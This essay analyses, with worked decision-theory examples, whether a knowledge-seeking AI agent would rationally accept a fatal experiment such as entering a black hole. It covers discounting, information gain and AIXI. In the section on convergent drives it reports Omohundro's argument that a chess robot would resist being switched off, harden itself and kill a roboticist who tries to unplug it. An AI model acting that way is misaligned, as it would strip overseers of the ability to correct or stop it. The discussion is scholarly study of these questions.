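# Whether a Knowledge-Seeking Agent Could Rationally Give Up Its Existence for a Discovery, and Which Utility Functions Would Prevent It

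## What does it mean for an agent to want knowledge, and for it to die?

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, a knowledge-seeking agent is one that values learning about its environment and nothing else. Most learning agents explore so that they can later do something else better, such as win more games or earn more money, but a knowledge-seeking agent has no later task. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements several such agents in software, gives one reason for studying them, which is that they only explore, so the usual trade-off between exploring and exploiting disappears. A knowledge-seeking agent has to exist in order to learn, so it has a reason to survive. Yet some experiments teach a great deal and destroy whoever runs them, and it is not obvious that an agent that cares only about learning should refuse one.

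Suppose that such an agent can steer itself into a black hole. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon comes back out, not even light. Whether the agent reaches the horizon intact depends partly on the hole's mass. If the hole has the mass of the Sun, gravity pulls so much harder on the near end of a falling body than on the far end that the body stretches apart as it approaches the horizon. Two physicists explain in The Conversation's *Could a human enter a black hole to study it?* that this difference in pull is almost zero at the horizon of a supermassive hole, so a traveller crosses unharmed if no hot gas surrounds the hole. NASA (2024) simulated a camera falling into a non-rotating hole of 4.3 million solar masses, about the mass of the one at the centre of the Milky Way. In the simulation, the difference in pull destroys the camera 12.8 seconds after it crosses the horizon.

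A heavier hole allows a longer stay. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, calculated that the maximum time inside grows in proportion to the mass, from a fraction of a second for a hole of stellar mass to perhaps hours for a supermassive one. A rocket can stretch a shorter stay towards that maximum but never past it. (They treat only straight falls, and they assume a traveller that tidal forces cannot break, so their times are not comparable with NASA's.)

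An agent that falls into a black hole can therefore make observations before it is destroyed, and it can make more by choosing a more massive hole. It cannot send these observations out, and no later self can build on them, so the value of the trip depends on what the agent itself learns before the end. A fatal experiment is an action that yields information and ends the agent's existence, either for certain or with a stated probability. The timing matters because an agent learns nothing from a bomb that destroys it before its instruments register anything.

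### Utility, reward and discounting

A utility function assigns a number to each possible history or outcome. For a chess-playing robot, the number might be how many games it wins. To compare actions, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. An exhibition game that the robot is sure to win has an expected utility of 1. A tournament in which it has a one-in-four chance of winning eight games, and otherwise wins none, has an expected utility of 2, so the robot enters the tournament. An agent wants knowledge in this sense if its utility function assigns higher numbers to histories in which it learns more, whether or not it feels curious.

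The case for maximising expected utility rests on a theorem from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explains that an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never end up better off. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not limit their content. An agent can therefore rationally prefer a few seconds inside a black hole, followed by nothing, to a century of safe astronomy, provided that its other choices are consistent with that preference. "Rational" in this thin sense means maximising expected utility, whatever the utility function is.

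Reward is narrower than utility. It is a number that the agent receives at each step as part of what it observes, and a reward-driven agent maximises the expected sum of those numbers. Aslanides treats this agent as the special case in which utility at each step equals the latest reward. The difference can matter a good deal, as it does for a chess robot Omohundro imagines, which counts its wins in an internal register. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it does best to raise the number directly and stop playing, but it gains nothing from this if its utility depends on the games themselves. A knowledge-seeking agent's utility comes from changes in its own beliefs rather than from a number supplied from outside.

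A discount factor lets an agent weigh the near future against the far. It is a number below 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, one unit of utility ten steps away counts for 0.35 now, and one unit per step forever adds up to 10. Nine-tenths of that total comes from the first 22 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the total is 100, and it takes the first 230 steps to reach the same share. An agent's continuation value is the expected discounted utility it would still collect if it stayed alive. Unless its utility function separately penalizes death, the agent loses only this value by dying, so a patient agent has more to lose than an impatient one with the same discoveries ahead of it.

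### Measuring what an agent learns

Information gain measures, in bits, how far an observation moves an agent's probabilities over hypotheses. Aslanides computes it as the agent's entropy before the observation minus its entropy after. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and changing the sign. If an agent gives a probability of one half to a coin being fair and one half to it being two-headed, its entropy before any toss is 1 bit, the amount that one yes-or-no answer would remove.

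Now the agent tosses the coin once. It expects heads with probability 3/4, since the two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does half the time. After the toss, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the result, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of "two-headed" afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain |
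|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.918 bits | 0.082 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Before the toss, the agent's expected gain is 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.311 bits. For an agent that values information gain alone, this is the expected utility of one toss. Further tosses add to it, but the expected total from this coin never exceeds the 1 bit of uncertainty the agent began with. Once the agent knows which coin it has, it has no reason to toss again.

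Subtracting entropies can give a negative "gain" even when the agent has plainly learned something. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the coin is fair and then sees heads. Its confidence drops to about 82%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead measures the size of the shift in belief and is never negative; here it is 0.04 bits. Averaged over both possible results, the two measures agree at 0.09 bits, so an agent planning its next experiment can use either.

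Aslanides derives the same average in another form, as the distance between each hypothesis's predictions and the agent's overall prediction, weighted by how much the agent believes the hypothesis. An experiment is informative, in other words, when the hypotheses still in play disagree about its result. This bears directly on the black hole. If the agent is already sure what it would observe inside, the fall yields close to zero bits, however spectacular the view. (Formal knowledge-seeking agents come in several types, and some of them score improbable observations instead of changed beliefs.)

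### Why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive

None of these definitions mentions a wish to go on existing. According to a well-known argument, such a wish tends to appear anyway. The argument depends on the difference between terminal goals, which an agent values for themselves, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they serve a terminal goal. For the chess robot, winning is a terminal goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one.

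Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess robot will resist being turned off unless its builders take special precautions. Its utility function counts only chess, and it can't play chess while it is off, so futures in which it is off score very low. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids low-scoring futures, and it doesn't need to feel fear to do so. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that the same reasoning would lead the robot to harden itself physically, store its data redundantly, and even kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function gives murder no negative weight.

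In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future will, in many situations, have an instrumental reason to survive, because its later actions could make the goal more likely to be achieved. This holds even if the agent places no terminal value (Bostrom's word is "final") on its survival. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", a term Bostrom dislikes because it suggests an inner tug. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but we don't say they have a drive to do so.

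Bostrom claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. The degree depends on how much the agent's continued existence would add to its terminal goal, and something else may add more. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 further games if it stays on, and an engineer offers to melt it down for parts for a better robot that would win 1,500. The robot accepts if its utility function counts games won by any robot, but refuses if the function counts only its own wins. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a similar exception to the argument, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take over.

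A knowledge-seeking agent faces the same kind of comparison, measured in bits instead of games. Staying out of the black hole is worth the agent's continuation value, and going in is worth what the agent expects to learn before it is destroyed. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument gives good reason to think that the continuation value will often be large, but not that it will always be the larger of the two.

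The argument is also fairly informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the case for such subgoals intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine the wider thesis for agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their existing desires, but neither is a bias towards survival as such.

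### What counts as death

The formal models need a definition of death that does not depend on having a body. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model an agent and its environment as taking turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Formally, the agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, and it needs the latest observation before it can act again. Death means that no more observations arrive, so the agent can take no more actions.

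Martin and colleagues also define death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same observation forever, whatever it does. By this definition, an agent that still runs but can never again learn or affect anything would be dead. For a knowledge-seeking agent, the difference hardly matters, since it can learn nothing more under either definition.

The definition is harder to apply to software agents, because they can copy themselves. Suppose the agent sends a copy into the black hole and keeps the original at a safe distance. The copy's history includes the new observations and then ends, while the original's continues without them because the copy can send nothing back. The definition applies to each history, but it doesn't settle whose learning the agent's utility function counts when the agent is deciding whether to make the copy. If the function counts information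 gained by any copy, the agent loses little by sending one in beyond the resources used to make it. If it counts only what the deciding agent will learn, someone has to specify which of the two successors is that agent. The standard models don't address this question because they assume a single agent with a single history, separate from its environment. Aslanides acknowledges that real agents are part of the world they act in.

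Omohundro expects machines to spread copies of themselves for protection, which makes losing any one copy less of a catastrophe. He still thinks each copy would usually try to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'. Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that for software that can switch bodies or duplicate itself exactly, preserving one particular implementation may matter little, and continuity of goals may be a key aspect of survival. That seems right for a chess goal, which any copy can serve equally well. It fits a goal of learning less well, because the original outside the black hole shares the lost copy's goal but has none of its discoveries.

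Backups have the same problem. If an agent stores a copy of itself before falling into the black hole and someone later restores it, the copy resumes from the moment of storage, without the knowledge of the interior that the trip was meant to gain. In most dangerous experiments, the agent could solve this by radioing its readings to the backup as they came in. No signal can get out of a black hole, so it is a harder test than an exploding laboratory.

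Whether suspension is death depends on whether it is permanent. If an engineer pauses the agent for a thousand years and then restarts it, the agent receives another observation, so it was never dead. No time has passed in the agent's own steps, so an agent that discounts by the step loses nothing through the delay. If nobody ever restarts it, it died when the pause began. The agent cannot distinguish these cases when the pause begins, so beforehand it can only estimate the probability that somebody will restart it.

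### AIXI

Many of the formal results concern AIXI, an idealised reward-driven agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In Aslanides's account, AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in and considers every one that a computer program could produce. Each environment starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all the environments consistent with what it has observed. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K in general, but theorists can prove things about it. The probabilities AIXI assigns to possible next observations can sum to less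 than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Replacing AIXI's reward with information gain turns it into a knowledge-seeking agent that considers the same environments.

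## When does a fatal experiment have the higher expected utility?

In simple cases, it takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compare what an agent would learn inside the black hole with its continuation value outside. (The calculations in bits per year are original illustrations with invented figures, not results from the literature.)

### The threshold

Suppose safe research teaches the agent g bits a year forever, and the agent's discount factor is d per year. Its continuation value is g + dg + d²g + … = g/(1 − d). Suppose the agent also gets a single chance to run a fatal experiment that would teach it F bits before it dies. It learns nothing afterwards, so accepting is worth F, and the agent accepts if F exceeds g/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, the threshold is 10g, so an agent that learns 1 bit a year turns down a fatal experiment worth 9 bits and accepts one worth 11.

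Suppose the agent also has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at the end of each year, whatever it does. It collects next year's bits only if it is still alive, so they now count for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of their value instead of 0.9. The threshold falls to g/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9g. A constant risk of death has the same effect as extra impatience, and it lowers the threshold most for patient agents. The table shows the threshold that F has to exceed.

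| Discount factor | No other risk | 5% risk a year | 20% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2g | 1.9g | 1.7g |
| 0.9 | 10g | 6.9g | 3.6g |
| 0.99 | 100g | 16.8g | 4.8g |

With no other risk of destruction, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 demands ten times as much from a fatal experiment as an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. If both face a 20% yearly risk of destruction, the first demands only about a third more than the second.

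Many dangerous experiments kill only some of the time. Suppose the experiment replaces one year's safe research and kills the agent with probability p. The agent gives up this year's g bits for certain, and with probability p it also gives up the rest of its future, which is worth d × g/(1 − d). It accepts if F exceeds g + p × d × g/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, this threshold is (1 + 9p)g, which is 10g for certain death and 1.9g for a one-in-ten chance of it. The threshold is the same if the experiment is available every year, so an agent that accepts the one-in-ten gamble once will accept it every year and last ten years on average.

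An agent choosing among several fatal experiments can't add up the information they would give, because it can run only one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a small world with two unknown bits. The agent's first action reveals whichever bit it chooses, and every later observation is zero. If death means receiving the same observation forever, this agent dies on its first move. No policy learns both bits, so the agent does best by choosing the one it is less sure of.

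### One-time and standing offers

Most research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a constant yield is a simplification. Suppose safe research yields 1 bit in year 0, 0.8 bits in year 1, 0.64 bits in year 2 and so on, falling by a fifth each year. With d = 0.9, the total is worth 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57 bits, in year 0. If the agent gets one chance, in year 0, to run a fatal experiment worth 3 bits, it refuses.

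The answer changes if the offer stays open, because the agent can do some safe research first and run the fatal experiment later. Waiting a year gains the agent that year's safe yield but delays the 3 bits, which reduces their value by (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.3 bits. The agent therefore waits as long as a year of safe research yields more than 0.3 bits. The yield is 0.33 bits in year 5 and 0.26 in year 6, so the agent runs the fatal experiment in year 6, after six years of safe research. Viewed from year 0, this plan is worth 4.67 bits, compared with 3 for running the experiment at once and 3.57 for never running it.

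The agent would die sooner if the offer were about to expire. By year 1 its remaining safe research is worth only 2.86 bits, so it would accept a now-or-never offer of 3 bits. If the offer stayed open, the agent would live five years longer.

All this assumes that the agent learns nothing about the inside of the black hole from six years of research outside it, so the fatal experiment is still worth 3 bits. If safe research gradually answered the same questions, the fatal experiment would lose value too. Suppose it also lost a fifth each year, so that it was worth 2.4 bits in year 1 and 1.92 in year 2. The agent would then refuse it every year, because the fatal experiment can become the better choice only if safe research loses value faster.

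A high risk of death doesn't have the same effect. An agent that learns 1 bit a year and has a 20% yearly chance of dying also values its future at 3.57 bits, so at first it refuses a fatal experiment that would yield 3 bits. But because its prospects are the same every year, it keeps refusing for as long as it lives.

### Why safe research runs dry

If an agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can't expect to keep learning from safe research at a steady rate forever. Expected information gain is an expected fall in entropy, so the yearly gains add up to the agent's starting entropy minus the entropy it expects to have left at the end. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of the agent's prior, the probabilities it gave its hypotheses before it observed anything. An agent that starts with 100 bits of uncertainty can't expect to learn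 1 bit a year for more than a century.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this bound to show that an agent's exploration is limited if its probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses it to prove that a similarly designed agent's probability of exploring goes to zero.

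The bound also implies that if a fatal experiment remains available at a fixed positive value F, however small, an agent that discounts the future and has a finite-entropy prior will eventually run it, unless something else kills the agent first. If the agent kept refusing, its expected future gains would shrink towards zero and at some point be worth less than F. From then on it would do better to run the experiment, so refusing for ever can't be its best plan.

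Not every prior has finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues guarantee it by giving each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−K(1 + ε)), where ε is a small positive number, instead of AIXI's 2^(−K), so that weight falls slightly faster as complexity increases. Without such a guarantee, an agent might face an endless row of sealed boxes, each containing a coin that it thinks equally likely to show heads or tails. By opening one box a year, it could learn 1 bit a year forever, and with d = 0.9 it would never accept a fatal experiment worth less than 10 bits.

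The information gained from each observation can shrink even when the total available is unlimited. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) study an agent that learns an unknown function from noisy data. The agent could always learn the function's values to more decimal places, so there is no limit to how much it could learn. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gain from each further observation still shrinks to zero.

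How fast the gain shrinks depends on the problem. For a function with two inputs and moderate smoothness (a value of 2), the guaranteed rate implies that the gain halves when the agent has eight times as much data. With eight inputs and the same smoothness, halving it takes 64 times as much. In a complicated world, an agent could therefore have good reason to stay out of the black hole for a very long time.

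Caron and colleagues point out that the result need not hold for agents that seek prediction errors instead of information. A television showing random static never stops producing prediction errors, so such an agent could keep watching it and have no reason to accept a fatal experiment with a modest payoff.

How the agent measures learning also matters, because a fatal experiment tends to deliver its results all at once. Viteri and colleagues compare two ways of investigating a world with four unknown bits (sixteen possibilities). The first reveals all four bits at once. The second reveals three, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. An agent that measures learning by information gain prefers the first, because it yields 4 bits rather than 3.

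An agent could instead count the total absolute change in its probabilities. Each of the three separate revelations would score 1, for a total of 3, while the single jump to certainty would score 1.875. Viteri and colleagues find that this agent prefers the slower, incomplete method at every discount factor from 0.9 up. Neither method is dangerous in their example, but if the complete revelation were fatal, the agent that counts bits would choose it and the agent that counts changes in probability would not.

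### Postponing for ever

Without discounting, a standing offer of a fatal experiment may have no best response. In the example where safe research loses a fifth of its yield each year, that research adds up to 5 bits if it continues forever, and the fatal experiment adds 3 more whenever the agent runs it. The agent learns 6.69 bits in all if it runs the experiment after six years, and 7.94 if it waits twenty. Each further year of waiting adds a little, so no date is best, and the total approaches 8 bits without reaching it. But an agent that postpones the experiment forever learns only 5 bits, less than if it had run the experiment at any date from year 3 on.

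Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simpler example of the same problem. An agent chooses between two actions at every step. If it first takes action 1 at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it never receives any other reward. It earns 0.5 by first taking action 1 at step 2 and 0.99 by waiting until step 100, but it gets nothing if it never takes action 1. Because rewards aren't discounted, the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, so no policy is optimal.

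The utility function in this example is not continuous. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the utility of the whole history as closely as we like. Here, the history in which the agent never takes action 1 has a utility of 0, but another history can match it for a million steps, include action 1 at the next step, and have a utility above 0.999999. The utility function in the black hole example is also discontinuous, because the agent could still enter after any number of years outside. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. Discounting makes the utility function in the black hole example continuous, because it gives events in the distant future almost no weight.

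A fixed deadline also solves the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives knowledge-seeking agents a finite horizon, a step after which learning no longer counts, and notes that optimal policies then exist. An undiscounted agent with a fixed deadline does safe research until the last step, then runs the fatal experiment if that would teach it more than one more step of safe research. Leike also allows the horizon to depend on the current step. If the horizon is always ten years away, the agent keeps planning to run the fatal experiment in ten years and never runs it.

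Discounting also gives an agent a reason to learn things sooner. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, or only watch it. An agent that values information gain will inspect the machine at every discount factor below 1. Without discounting, inspecting and watching are both worth 2 bits, because watching eventually removes the same uncertainty.

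If inspection were fatal, rather than harmless as in the original example, it would be worth 1 bit, the answer to a question the agent thinks equally likely to go either way. Without discounting, watching is worth 2 bits, so the agent would watch. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, watching is worth about 1.3 bits, so the agent would still watch. With a factor of 0.5, watching is worth only about 0.24 bits, and the agent would choose the fatal inspection.

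### When the last observation arrives

So far, the agent has always received its F bits before dying. Martin and colleagues instead define death so that the observation and reward due at the fatal step never arrive, and the agent loses whatever the fatal action would have revealed. They prove that an action leading to certain, immediate death has a value of exactly 0. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment therefore avoids such an action whenever it has an alternative with positive value. For a knowledge-seeking agent, this means that F is 0, and no amount of impatience can make the experiment worthwhile.

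Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much can depend on one lost observation. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 2 also has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction, and if it does, the agent doesn't receive that step's reward. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on.

- If the agent always chooses action 1, it collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1.
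- If it always chooses action 2, it receives each reward only if it has survived every step up to and including that one. Its expected total is 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy has the higher expected utility. If each reward instead arrives before the environment determines whether the agent dies, the first reward is certain, the second depends on surviving one step, and the third on surviving two. The risky policy is then worth 2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + …) = 4/3, which is more than the safe policy is worth, even though the risk of death is the same.

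The threshold for experiments that kill only some of the time explains both results. With g = 1 and d = p = 1/2, the risky action's expected reward must exceed 1.5. If death comes before the reward, the agent receives 2 only half the time, so the expected reward is 1, which is too low. If the reward comes first, the expected reward is 2. If a dying agent still received its reward with probability q, the expected reward would be 1 + q, so the risky policy would have the higher expected utility once q exceeded 1/2.

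The agent in this example is also very impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky action would have to yield more than 5.5 to be the better choice, so the safe policy would have the higher expected utility no matter when the reward arrived. Getting the reward in time makes the risky action better only for discount factors below 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the end of a predicted history has to mean death, since it could mean only that the agent's model has stopped making predictions. They consider an agent that treats what follows as unknown and assumes the worst. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent assumes a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of the risky policy above 2/3, to 4/3, and the agent now prefers it. If the environment really does end, the agent has wrongly treated its death as an unknown future and counted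 rewards it will never receive.

Whether falling into the black hole has the higher expected utility depends heavily on how often the agent receives observations. In the 12.8 seconds that NASA's simulated camera lasts beyond the horizon, an agent that receives one observation a minute may learn nothing, but an agent that receives ten a second gets up to 128. The agent's sensors also limit how much it can learn. In the formula that Caron and colleagues use, the expected information gain from an observation can't exceed the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe. For a sensor with 256 possible readings, this is at most 8 bits, so 128 readings can provide at most 1,024 bits. If the agent's utility function counts only what it learns itself, readings that reach only other researchers after its death add nothing.

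### When learning outweighs survival

Suppose the agent gets a one-time offer of an experiment that is certain to kill it. Let q be the probability that the agent receives the result in time, r its yearly risk of dying anyway, and k the fraction of its safe yield that remains from one year to the next. The agent accepts if q × F exceeds g/(1 − d × (1 − r) × k).

A short horizon (a low d), a high background risk and little left to learn each lower the threshold, and together they lower it further, though never below g, the yield of a single safe year. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99, no other risk and a steady yield needs a prize worth 100g. If it also faces a 20% yearly risk of death and its yield shrinks by a fifth each year, it needs only 2.7g. A very large prize can outweigh even a long and productive future, unless the utility function also contains a survival term, which would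 raise the threshold. But if the agent can't receive the result in time (q is zero), the experiment is worth nothing to it, and it has no reason to enter the black hole, however large the prize or short its remaining future.

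## Is it rational to die for knowledge, and does it depend on what is valued?

The threshold calculation takes the agent's utility function as given. A critic could accept the arithmetic and still insist that an agent makes a mistake when it enters the black hole for a few seconds of learning. Whether the critic is right depends on what "rational" means and what kind of knowledge the agent values. People use "knowledge" for several different things, and the knower's death affects them differently.

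### Can a goal be unreasonable?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we can use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that reason alone cannot make us want anything. On this view, a desire can be mistaken only if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is water.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea a mathematical form in the 1940s, when they proved that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. They defined consistency by four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. If it prefers A to B, it must prefer a gamble that could yield A over an otherwise identical gamble that could yield B instead. Finally, if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble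 that yields either A or C must be better than B, and another must be worse.

Suppose A is making a discovery and surviving, B is surviving without the discovery, and C is dying without it. Under the last condition, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must accept some chance of death for the discovery, though the chance may be tiny. The conditions set no upper limit on the risk it may accept.

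The best argument for Hume's view is that it's hard to say what error an agent makes when it dies for a discovery that it ranks above a long life. It has true beliefs and calculates correctly. A critic can object that it is throwing away something valuable, but the agent doesn't value that thing. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about superintelligent AI, describes a mind that spends a million years and a whole galaxy testing kinds of cheesecake, then turns the other galaxies into copies of the best one. A human would find this unbearably dull, but the mind does nothing foolish by its own preferences.

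Derek Parfit gave a well-known reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences aren't circular and he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, yet he seems irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how pain feels. Sharon Street (2009) defends the Humean answer that we find the man irrational because we assume he will mind the pain when Tuesday comes. If he won't, it's much less clear what he is getting wrong.

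Even if Parfit is right that some goals are unreasonable, knowledge is probably not one of them. W. D. Ross counted it among the few things that are good in themselves. The agent's discount factor is easier to criticize. With a yearly factor of 0.9, an agent that learns 1 bit a year will die for 11 bits, although it would have learned 100 over the next century. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment than another. If he was right, this agent resembles Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays, since it gives up most of the knowledge it could have had only because that knowledge would come later.

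This seems a fair complaint against an agent that dies early out of impatience, but it doesn't apply to every fatal experiment. An agent that doesn't discount and can safely learn only 5 more bits still learns more in total by accepting a one-time offer of 6 bits followed by death.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers the expected utility of a later decision by first looking at free evidence, which might seem to support the agent that enters the black hole. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

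Suppose a mining robot has time to dig only one of two shafts. One holds 10 tonnes of ore and the other holds none, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the ore is in shaft A. If it digs A at once, it expects 6 tonnes. It could first run a free test that picks the right shaft 80% of the time.

| Test result | Probability of the result | Best shaft to dig | Chance that it holds the ore | Expected ore |
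|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | A | 0.857 | 8.57 tonnes |
| B | 0.44 | B | 0.727 | 7.27 tonnes |

Averaged over the two results, the robot expects 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8 tonnes, 2 more than without the test. A test that is right only 55% of the time would add nothing, because A would remain the better choice even if the test indicated B. The robot would dig A whatever the result and still expect 6 tonnes.

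The expected yield can't fall, because the robot is always free to ignore the result. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen e. The theorem then says:

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best action for each result. The right side is the value of choosing one action for all results, which is the same as deciding without looking.

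The proof assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and that gathering the evidence doesn't change what the actions would achieve. It also assumes the agent can still perform the same actions afterwards. The theorem fails without such restrictions, and Schwarz calls its usual conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

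A fatal experiment leaves the agent with no later decision to improve. If the test destroys the robot before it can dig, the robot expects no ore, even if the test is never wrong. If a perfect test destroys the robot with probability c, the robot expects 10 × (1 − c) tonnes, so it should run the test only if c is below 0.4. For the 80% test, the limit is 0.25. This reasoning can justify some risk of death, but not certain death.

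That leaves two reasons to run a fatal experiment. A second robot might receive the result and dig the right shaft, which helps if the first robot's utility function counts ore that others dig. Or the agent might value the knowledge for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts human curiosity, which treats discovery as an end in itself, with calculating how useful new information is likely to be. It expects a superintelligence to rely mostly on the calculation. Such an agent would dig up an odd patch of ground in case it hid treasure, but it would see no point in learning something in its last second of existence.

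### Four things the agent might value

We might describe any of the four agents in the table as caring about knowledge. The transmitter works only until the agent reaches the horizon.

| What the agent values | Does it outlast the agent? | Without a transmitter | With a transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it will know at a later date | No | Stays out | Stays out |
| The event of discovering | The event can't be undone, but no more follow | Enters if the expected discovery exceeds the threshold | Does the same |
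| The feeling of awe | No | Enters only if it can't get enough awe safely | Does the same |
| Knowledge existing anywhere at a later date | Yes, if someone keeps a record | Stays out | Approaches, reports and turns back if it can |

**Its own later knowledge.** Suppose the agent's utility is the number of bits it will know a hundred years from now. If it is dead by then, it knows nothing, so no discovery is worth certain death. It will still accept some risks. Suppose it expects to know 600 bits if it stays safe, and an experiment with a 10% chance of killing it would add F bits if it survives. It accepts the experiment when 0.9 × (600 + F) exceeds 600, so F must be at least 67 bits. If it expects to know only 60 bits, 7 are enough. It therefore becomes more cautious as it learns, whereas an agent that values information gain doesn't count the knowledge it already has. After the hundred years,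 its utility function gives it no reason to survive.

**Discovery.** An agent might instead value the moment of finding something out. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes a way to measure this. The agent stores its past observations in compressed form, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when it notices a new regularity. For example, a thousand decimal digits that look random take about 3,322 bits to store. If the agent realises that they are digits of pi, it can replace them with a program of perhaps a few hundred bits, which gives it a reward of about 3,000 bits. It gets no reward for seeing the same pattern again, and random static never gives it any because there is no pattern to find. Schmidhuber's earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), reserves the word "discovery"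 for an unusually large breakthrough in compression.

Finding a pattern takes computing time as well as data. In a few seconds beyond the horizon, this agent might record a thousand bits and be destroyed before it could make sense of them. It would then have made no compression progress, which gives it an extra reason to choose a heavier hole. It also has an extra reason to stay outside, because it can make discoveries by thinking harder about old data, as mathematicians do. An ideal Bayesian agent can't do this, since it has already drawn every conclusion that its data support.

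If the agent finds the pattern inside the hole, its death doesn't change the fact that it did, even if nobody else ever knows. A transmitter therefore makes no difference to its decision.

**Awe.** The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt, in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003), argue that all clear cases of awe have two features: a person perceives something vast, and they need to revise their existing understanding because the experience doesn't fit it. Schmidhuber's agent earns its reward when it succeeds in understanding something, but a person can feel awe while failing to understand, and so could die in awe without having learned anything. Awe can also be unpleasant. Keltner and Haidt list threat among the things that alter its tone, and *Awe as a meaning making emotion* describes it as blissful, dreadful or a mixture of the two.

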